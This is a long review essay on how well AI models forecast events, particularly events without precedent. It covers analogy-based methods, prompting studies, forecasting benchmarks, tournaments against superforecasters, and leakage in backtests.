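*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a constant forecast equal to how often the outcome occurred in a group of similar questions. A model then gets no credit for a low score that comes only from the rarity of the event. This deals with only part of the problem, because an unprecedented event has no such group.

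### Structured analogies with human experts

Experts seem to forecast better from precedents when they follow a procedure. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided judgement was right 32% of the time, while a fixed procedure based on experts' own analogies was right 46% of the time.

Green and Armstrong's working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), says they expected this because they suspected that people pick one analogy that supports their view and then stop looking. When US officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, they relied on the port of Milford Haven in Britain as the closest comparison, although the port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

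The conflicts were real and included one country's threat to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam, a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. The researchers disguised those that had already ended. Each expert listed as many analogies as possible, noted how each was like and unlike the new case, and rated its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matched each analogy's outcome to one of three to six possible outcomes of the new conflict. The researchers used the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast. For example, one expert compared the takeover bid to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3), so the researchers used the outcome matched to the bank takeover.

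| Source of forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Expert offered one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert offered two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The procedure beat unaided judgement on seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where it was right 57% of the time and unaided experts were right 73% of the time. Discussing the case with others did not help, and neither did long experience as a conflict specialist.

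Green and Armstrong also tested four ways of combining all the analogies, including some that weighted them by similarity. These were right 39% to 40% of the time, less often than the single closest analogy. A weighted formula like the one for border crises may therefore lose accuracy by including weaker cases. The experts' final predictions, made after listing their analogies, were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, but applying the rule to the same analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

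The study was small, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. They also counted as "unaided" 44 forecasts from experts who had tried and failed to find analogies. Experts who could recall two cases from their own experience may have known more about that kind of conflict, so the 60% can't be credited to the analogies alone.

The procedure also predicts a single outcome rather than a probability, but the results suggest a rough limit on confidence. If the closest analogy's outcome recurs a little under half the time, a forecaster who gives that outcome a 90% chance is badly overconfident, at least in conflicts like these.

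Asking people to imagine a reference class did not have the same benefit. In a companion study, *The Ombudsman* (2007), novices forecast conflicts by imagining 100 similar situations and saying how often each decision would occur. Their 89 forecasts (a count from Overcoming Bias' *Elusive Conflict Experts*, which quotes the study's abstract) were no more accurate than 96 from novices who just picked the most likely decision. Imagined cases contain no information that the forecaster didn't already have.

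### Telling models to use base rates

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested similar instructions in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench and four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, after all four models' training cutoffs.

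Five of the prompts relate directly to precedents. "Base rate first" asked for the historical frequency of similar events, then an adjustment for the details of the case. "Frequency" asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" "Multiple reference classes" asked for several classes, with more weight on the more informative ones. "Analogy" told the model to consider how a similar past event unfolded. "Bayesian" told it to start from a prior probability and revise it after each new piece of information. The table shows the change in Brier score with each prompt, and negative numbers are improvements.

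| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Analogy | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Bayesian | +0.030 | +0.025 |

No prompt reliably improved forecasts in the main analysis, which accounted for differences between questions and between models and corrected for the number of prompts tested. In the simpler analysis, the frequency and base-rate prompts reliably helped, but the analogy prompt did not. The Bayesian prompt reliably made forecasts worse in both analyses. It also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning.

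A second experiment combined the better prompts and added the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably improved on the plain request.

The analogy prompt directly tested the effect of telling a model to use a precedent, and it made almost no difference. But the test conditions were unfavourable. Many of the questions asked whether a temperature or an interest rate would rise within a week, and historical analogies don't help much with those. The models received only the question and had no search tools, so any precedent had to come from memory. Schoenegger and colleagues also did not report which precedents the models used or whether those precedents fitted the questions. The models were weak forecasters to begin with, with average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

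### Replaying similar past events

A program can find a precedent and show it to the model, instead of telling the model to think of one. *AnRe* (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) does this with databases that record political events in a fixed form, such as "Barack Obama, visit, Malaysia" with a date. The model has to fill in a missing party, such as the country that Canada will sign an agreement with on a given day.

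The program first groups countries, people and organisations whose names have similar meanings. It then looks for a past event in which a similar party did the same thing, such as Russia signing an agreement with Belarus. It collects events from just before that agreement and from further back, and the model writes an account of how they led to it. The program then shows the model this worked example and Canada's history, and asks it to choose among the likely partners.

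Tang and colleagues then removed one component at a time, using 200 test events from each of four databases and the small model InternLM2-7B. The table gives the share of events for which the model's first choice was right.

| Version | ICEWS14 | ICEWS05-15 | ICEWS18 | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 34.6% | 38.9% | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| Without the analogous example | 30.0% | 34.7% | 22.0% | 11.7% |
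| Without recent history | 21.4% | 29.8% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

Removing the analogous example lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. That is a small difference for samples of 200, but accuracy fell in all four databases. Removing the recent history lowered it more, by about ten points on average. The model therefore learned something from a similar case, but the parties' own recent history was more useful.

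This experiment isolates the contribution of analogies better than the others, but it uses only a particular kind of precedent. The program uses a past event only if at least 300 related events came before it. It also matches cases by the type of party and the type of action, which is closer to surface similarity than to a shared cause. Diplomatic visits and agreements recur constantly, so almost nothing in the databases is unprecedented. The score measures whether the model names the right party, not whether its probabilities are accurate.

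### From a base probability to a forecast

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that agents usually gather evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability without showing how the evidence led to it. Their system, AuditForecast, requires a base probability, followed by a separate adjustment for each further piece of evidence.

The adjustments apply to *odds*, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The agent gives each factor a multiplier, above 1 if it makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely:

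Final odds = base odds × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

In one example, the agent estimated the probability that Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. It calculated a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308, from the latest price and its usual daily movement. It then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 for the share's repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 for good company results. The final odds were 0.229, a probability of 19%. Three other research agents gave 43%, 45% and 75%. The price did not close above $300.

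Multiplying odds is valid only if the factors are independent, given the outcome. Suppose an event has a base probability of 10%, and an agent lists three factors that each triple the odds. Multiplying them all gives a forecast of 75%. If all three are signs of the same cause, the odds should triple only once, which gives 25%. AuditForecast therefore tells the agent to merge factors that share a cause. Precedents need the same check. If a forecaster considers the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 1957 relevant because they resemble COVID-19 in the same way, they are not two independent reasons to expect a second wave.

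Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast and an ordinary search agent, both with GPT-5.4, on 831 open questions that resolved in April and May 2026. The questions came from Polymarket, from Kalshi (another prediction market) and from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. These are the Brier scores:

| Source | Questions | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
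| Kalshi | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| FutureX | 49 | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | – |

AuditForecast was also the most accurate and the cheapest system in a comparison on 142 Polymarket questions with three deep-research agents, which browse dozens of pages before they answer. Two of those agents used different OpenAI models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the procedure. A narrower test on 37 events isolated it by having GPT-5.4 combine the same kinds of factors in free prose instead of multiplying odds. That version scored 0.0815, worse than the full system's 0.0764. The result supports the structured method, but 37 events are too few to establish so small a difference.

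The gains were largest where a good numerical model exists. On Polymarket's cryptocurrency questions, the score improved from 0.1599 to 0.1257, but on its sports questions it improved only from 0.2538 to 0.2517, which is slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. For stock prices, nearly 92% of the base probabilities came from a standard formula for how prices vary. The agent's adjustments added less to accuracy. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980 and the full forecast scored 0.0938. Cao and colleagues found that 73% of the adjustments on stock questions were in the right direction, but that the adjustments were too large far more often than too small.

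None of these base probabilities measures skill with historical analogies. Every question also resolved within a week, which leaves little room for events without precedent. If no quantitative model fits, the agent's instructions are to start from its best qualitative assessment. So for an unprecedented event, the base probability would come from the same kind of unaided judgement the system is meant to replace, and only the adjustments would be explicit.

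### Separating precedents from everything else

Two other experiments give models lessons from earlier cases. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a model forecast events in simulated strategy games between civilisations. Without help, it scored −0.034 on a measure of Brier improvement, where higher is better. A note of about 11,000 characters with lessons from three earlier games raised the score to −0.015, while base rates raised it to +0.012. The note helped more with forecasts of quantities. All the games follow the same rules, so an earlier game is a much more reliable guide to the next one than one war is to another.

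In *CauProphet*, Wu and Lu (2026) built an agent that stores causal explanations from past tasks along with the conditions under which they hold. Before reusing an explanation, it checks whether those conditions are present in the new case, a check that the EU sanctions forecast lacked. On 24 questions from the FutureSim replay, its accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 21.3% for an ordinary agent with the same model. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance, and Wu and Lu's agent also had other tools that the ordinary one lacked.

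No test described here isolates what historical analogies add to a probability forecast for an unprecedented event. A suitable test would ask one model the same open questions with no precedents, with well-matched precedents, and with poorly matched precedents of the same length. The poorly matched precedents are needed because extra text can change a forecast just by making the model reason for longer. If they improved the score as much as the well-matched ones, the analogies themselves would have added nothing.

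## Live tournaments against the best human forecasters

Researchers can check whether models' probabilities are accurate even without a test that isolates the effect of analogies. Live tournaments offer the cleanest check because forecasts are due before the events happen, so models cannot have seen the outcomes. A system can still copy another forecaster's answer, and tournaments differ in how well they prevent that.

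FutureEval is a tournament series for AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. In spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. On a third of the questions, the AI systems (which Metaculus calls bots) competed with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains that the professionals had three days for each question. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

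### How a forecasting agent works

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a strong system built by the company Cassi AI. To answer the FutureEval question of whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026, a system like Cassi's first breaks it into smaller questions, which might include whether OpenAI has hired banks and how long other companies took to file after doing so. It then writes search queries, collects recent documents and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

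In a system like this, a precedent affects the forecast only if a sub-question asks for it, a document mentions it, or one of the models recalls it. The sub-questions therefore determine much of what the system retrieves.

Metaculus also runs simpler bots, each built on a different model. They search the news, answer a roughly 30-line prompt five times, and combine the five forecasts. In each answer, they must state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes". The prompt also includes advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for most questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions that spring resolved "no". But it also lowers the probabilities the bots give to unprecedented events, including those that go on to happen.

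More elaborate agents have overtaken these simple bots. The best simple bot came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) attributes much of the agents' strength to how much research they can do. An agent from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an agent can look up a historical base rate for almost every part of a question, which is a large advantage where base rates exist. De Neufville also reports that agents sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make, and this weakness matters more when there are no base rates to look up.

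### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has equal numbers of two kinds of question. A program generates *dataset questions* by filling in templates with published data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus, where people are already betting on or forecasting the answers.

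In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi, which ranked highest, the p-value was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A high p-value does not rule out a small difference in accuracy.

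The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, published in October 2025, opened with a disagreement between two commentators about when AI would match top human forecasters. Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen expected one to two. On this benchmark, AI matched them in about nine months.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this significant because language models are well suited to dataset questions, where they can quickly look up data and establish base rates, while market questions "often require judgment about novel, one-off events". If that description is right, the result is direct evidence of how well AI can forecast unprecedented events. There are two objections to it, one about the human scores and one about the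 market prices.

### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters' scores come from one round in July 2024, when 39 of them answered a set of questions once. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison eight days after the institute's announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that AI systems have kept improving while the human scores have stayed the same. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although earlier randomised trials had found that teams forecast better than individuals.

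The age of the human baseline matters partly because forecasters have better tools now. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so a superforecaster in 2026 is probably more accurate than the same person was in 2024.

The two sides also answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, all from that single round, while AI systems have answered up to 3,076 from 33 rounds. To compare them, the benchmark subtracts the market's own squared error from the forecaster's on each question:

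Adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − market price's squared error

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's score, on its own questions, is −0.0220. The 95% intervals mostly overlap, running from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi. Cassi's first place on market questions means only that it beat the market by a slightly wider margin on a different set of questions.

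A comment on the institute's October 2025 post made the opposite objection, that comparing one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair to the model, since a median cancels out many individual errors. This objection is weaker for Cassi, which also combines several models' forecasts.

The institute acknowledges most of these limits, saying that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be out as of early December. Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 format would make the comparison current again, but only temporarily. It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates,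 on questions that public and private decision-makers propose.

### Repeating the market price

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system could do well by submitting that price or one close to it. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention this.

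Dominus tested how much forecasters add to the market price, using 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. When tested separately, both beat the market (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). Dominus considers these separate tests fair because other people had singled out the two before the analysis.

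Some of the 442 may have matched the price that forecasters saw. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with that price, but the adjusted score uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. The later price also makes the results for Cassi and the superforecasters more impressive, because they beat a price that the benchmark had not shown them.

A second calculation avoids this problem. ForecastBench publishes its results on an index from 0 to 100, on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50:

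Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Dominus estimated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.93, a level it called the "copier line". On the August leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored at or below that line. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it and Cassi 5.67 points above it, so neither was just copying the price.

Ordinary models still depended heavily on the price. The institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without it. They typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, little better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price itself would have scored higher than either. These models have no access to news, so an agent that can search would lose less without the price.

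People used the market price too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A good forecaster should use such information. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, by edflahavan, describes AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. It was less accurate than heavily traded markets, but its forecasts combined with the market price were more accurate than the price alone, so the AI was adding information that traders had missed.

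Good Judgment cites a different test, in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. Good Judgment chose this single example, and interest-rate decisions have decades of precedent.

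When a market question concerns an unprecedented event, the market price already reflects other people's judgement about which past cases are relevant and how much weight they deserve. A system that sees a price of 36% and forecasts 34% may have done none of this reasoning itself, so it can do well on such questions without being able to reason about novel events.

Half of the market questions were also close to settled, with prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, perhaps because more extreme prices leave little room for improvement.

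In its replies, the institute addressed the scoring more than the copying. It told Dominus that tournament entries have search tools, so the latest market price is the right standard for them. It had already disclosed that the most accurate models all had access to the crowd's forecast. A separate leaderboard holds forecasts that models made without seeing prices, but the institute plans to retire it, which would make it harder to tell how much a model contributes by itself.

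### Ten professionals against ten bots

Both objections apply less to FutureEval than to ForecastBench. FutureEval's human forecasters are current, and they can see one another's forecasts and discuss them, which is closer to the teamwork Good Judgment wants. The bots cannot see those forecasts, although they may find prediction markets on the same topics.

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. It chooses the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot cannot earn its place by being lucky on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The teams then receive a *head-to-head score*:

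Score = 100 × ln(b / p)

Here b is the probability the bots gave the actual outcome, and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 70%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or −15.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

The first five comparisons below come from the spring report, and the last comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The final column converts each average into the typical difference between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened.

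| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the outcome, compared with professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | 0.3% lower |

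The bots made no clear progress in the first four seasons, then nearly caught up with the professionals within a year. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals were leading "by a large margin", but it was citing Metaculus's published results up to mid-2025. The spring results did not come out until September.

The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, meaning that equally skilled teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time by chance. That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly six points on either side of −0.26, so the bots could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the professionals. The change since spring was also not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

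Individual results still favoured people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Wilson considers the team comparison more reliable, because luck is more likely to misplace someone in a ranking of many individuals. But the individual ranking better reflects the choice between consulting one very good forecaster and one AI system.

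Adding bots beyond a small team did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. In spring, the single best bot scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. The median cancels errors that differ from one bot to another, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share. If most bots chose the same famous but misleading precedent, their combined forecast would repeat the mistake.

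In the spring, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on the 27 questions that asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April. They lost by 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on the 9 multiple-choice ones. That would fit an advantage on questions with long data records, but the samples are small, and Wilson advises against putting much trust in the differences.

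### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions, usually about fifty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 humans finished first and second, and Preseen's system came third. The questions included who would win Nepal's election and whether the United States would attack Iran.

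AI systems did even better in the summer Cup. On 20 August, de Neufville found them in five of the top ten places, with a bot called laertes in first and the London company Mantic in fifth, about 127 points behind. According to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), Mantic finished ahead of all 676 participants. Eclibra is a Russian-language site whose listed author is an AI agent, so its details need some caution. Still, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) also cites the Cup as a contest where AI now equals or beats top human performance.

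The Cup is open to new forecasters as well as experienced ones, although Eclibra calls the 676 participants superforecasters. Beating all of them is an achievement, but a smaller one than beating 676 experts would be. Mantic's rise from fifth to first after 20 August suggests that a few late questions can decide the order. De Neufville describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. The autumn Cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026) and has no final result yet.

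### How many of the questions lack a close precedent?

Organisers sort questions by topic and format, not by how much precedent they have, so the share of unprecedented questions has to be estimated. The examples organisers and commentators give are a starting point.

| Question | Contest | Precedents | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record? | ForecastBench | Long temperature records | Ordinary |
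| Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup? | ForecastBench | Both players' earlier matches | Ordinary |
| How many vehicles will Tesla deliver in the first quarter of 2026? | FutureEval | Every earlier quarter | Ordinary |
| Who will win Nepal's election? | Metaculus Cup | Earlier elections | Ordinary |
| Will the US attack Iran? | Metaculus Cup | The June 2025 strikes | Ordinary, with one close precedent |
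| Will OpenAI file for a stock market listing by 15 March 2026? | FutureEval | Other companies' filings | New here |
| Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026? | FutureEval | A few loosely similar government actions | Loosely precedented |

None of the seven questions belongs to the hardest grade, where there is no agreed reference class. Tournament rules tend to exclude such questions because organisers need outcomes they can judge clearly within a few months. Even the Anthropic question is easier than predicting the event behind it, because it concerns a status on a fixed date and a forecaster can start from whether the designation is already in force.

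The first two examples are ForecastBench market questions, the kind the institute associates with novel events. Good Judgment calls these two dataset questions "in market clothing" because sports databases and climate records can settle them.

A rough upper estimate is that 8% of ForecastBench questions lack a close precedent. Each round has 500 questions, and the 250 dataset questions rest on existing data series and are almost never unprecedented. About half of the 250 market questions have a price near 0% or 100%, which leaves about 125 still in doubt. Even if a third of those lacked a close precedent, they would make up only about 42 of the 500 questions. For FutureEval, a reasonable guess is 10% to 20%, mostly of the new-here kind. The true share may be lower, because its organisers probably choose their more interesting questions as examples.

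The bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026, but that average could easily hide a weakness on a few unprecedented questions. If ten of the 99 were unprecedented and the bots scored −20 on them, as badly as they had done on all questions in mid-2025, a score of about +0.9 on the other 89 would produce the same average. The published averages therefore don't show whether the bots improved only on ordinary questions or on every kind.

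The bots' parity is good evidence that they are skilled at researching a question, weighing current news and using base rates over a few months. Alexander says the next task is to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions, including conditional ones.

Metaculus could look for a decline by having people label each question's grade before it resolves and then scoring each grade separately. The spring results suggest that it would take about 50 unprecedented questions to distinguish a five-point gap between bots and professionals from chance. If one question in ten qualifies and the professionals answer about 100 each season, collecting 50 would take five seasons. It would probably take longer, because the gap between the two teams is likely to vary more from question to question when they have no close precedent.

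## How accuracy varies with the supply of precedents

Collecting enough unprecedented questions on Metaculus would take years. With backtests, researchers can include as many unusual questions as they can find and score hundreds of forecasts as soon as the models make them, provided they can keep leakage out.

### Knowledge a model can't set aside

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training text can inflate a score. Two models were given past share prices and asked whether each share would go up, go down or stay about level. Some questions covered January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' training cutoffs, and others covered October 2025 to April 2026, after them. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

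| Model | Forecast | Correct before the cutoff | Correct after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One day ahead, large companies | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Six months ahead, mid-sized companies | 92.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One day ahead, large companies | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Six months ahead, mid-sized companies | 83.0% | 42.2% |

The models had probably read about what happened to those companies. One period may have been easier to predict than the other, but that can hardly explain a score of 92% based only on past prices.

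Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't reproduce real ignorance, according to 2026 research cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found the same problem in historical writing. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, stated the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period writing did not help.

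The team also asked about subjects that people understood differently in 1914, such as the cause of the disease beriberi. Experts judged only 64% of GPT-4o's answers plausible for the time. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which nobody in 1914 could have written.

GPT-4o is an old model, and this experiment tested prose rather than probability estimates. But anachronism is harder to spot in a forecast, because a probability of 90% looks the same whether the model reasoned its way to it or remembered the outcome.

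Researchers therefore test models on events after their training cutoffs, so each set of questions eventually becomes unusable for newer models. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 from a backtest covering late 2025 because its training ran to January 2026 and its answers showed leakage.

### Keeping later pages out of a search

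Their backtest, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), supplied the EU sanctions question. FutureSearch wrote the questions in October 2025 and, while they were still open, saved an average of about 10,100 web pages for each. Agents can search only those pages, which prevents later information from leaking in. Because every agent gets the same evidence on the same 1,417 questions, the test can detect a difference in Brier score as small as 0.004.

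In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out two drawbacks of using saved pages. The search tool ranks the pages using today's Google results, so a page that became prominent because of a later event can rise to the top. Researchers also have to collect the pages for each new period while its questions are still open.

In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let agents search the live web but filter the results. Another language model reads each result together with the question, its cutoff date and the true answer, and removes anything that postdates the cutoff or reveals the answer. For a question about a football match between Coventry and Leicester, it removed a result headed "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from two days after the cutoff. Filtering by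 date alone would miss many leaks. For example, a Yahoo Finance page of share prices has an old address but gains a new row every trading day.

Five models answered 61 questions with and without the filter, and their scores were 25 to 37 points lower out of 100 with it. GPT-5.4's score fell from 64 to 33. Part of this drop may be unwarranted, because a filter that has access to the answer can remove a legitimate prediction for being right. Wang and colleagues cite an article forecasting award nominations that the filter removed even though it was published two days before the announcement. If a filter removes correct predictions and leaves mistaken ones, the agent will be worse informed than a forecaster was at the time. Still, Chai and colleagues found that scores under the filter correlated strongly with scores on live questions.

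Wang and colleagues' backtest, FABench, combines a dated archive with a filtered search of live pages. The archive holds about 20 million news pages that Common Crawl copied before 1 July 2026 and old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. Every page in it predates that cutoff, so none can reveal a later event. In the live search, a model checks only whether each page's text was public before the cutoff, without seeing the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of the pages it reviewed.

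Agents improved about four fifths as much with the archive alone as with both the archive and live search, so leaked pages from live search can't account for most of the improvement.

### Accuracy by topic

Sorting questions by topic is the simplest way to look for differences between kinds of question. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions from early 2025, with 25 on each of six topics. Each model answered every question once from memory and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question opened. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

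| Topic | From memory | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Recent news improved forecasts about finance and sports but worsened those about entertainment and technology. One model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It first answered no, citing precedent and how slowly policy changes. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it wrongly answered yes. Recent news can therefore lead a model to stop relying on a sound precedent.

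Each topic had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points. The study's Brier scores are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly from memory. If its probabilities were on the same side of 50% as its answers, its Brier score could be no worse than 0.34, but the reported score is 0.40. The prompt asked for a yes or no and a level of confidence, so the calculation may have treated high confidence in a "no" as a high probability of "yes".

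FABench tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, agents that could search scored between 51.8 and 58.4. The models' average scores ranged from 49.1 on culture to 63.2 on health.

In FABench, searching raised the average score by 6.3 points on technology and 4.3 on finance, but lowered it by 0.7 on geopolitics. News did not help on geopolitics in Karkar and Chopra's test either. Wang and colleagues suggest that news about open geopolitical questions is mostly commentary and competing predictions. The two studies' results differ on culture and technology, perhaps because FABench's agents chose their own searches and could read whole pages.

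A question's topic is a poor guide to how many precedents it has. One geopolitics question in FABench is about the number of days on which North Korea will launch missiles over two months, and there is a long record of such launches. Other questions are hard by design despite a long record. For releases such as GDP growth, the task is to predict whether the new figure will exceed the last one, which can be close to a coin toss even with decades of data. FABench also includes one-off events such as elections and product launches. Scoring these separately from scheduled releases would come closer to measuring the effect of precedents than scoring by topic.

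### Comparing models with the base rate

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gives models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions and compares their forecasts with a constant base-rate forecast. On questions from after June 2025, the constant forecast had a Brier score of 0.216, while four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% better. The larger of two Qwen models was no better than the constant forecast, and the smaller one was worse.

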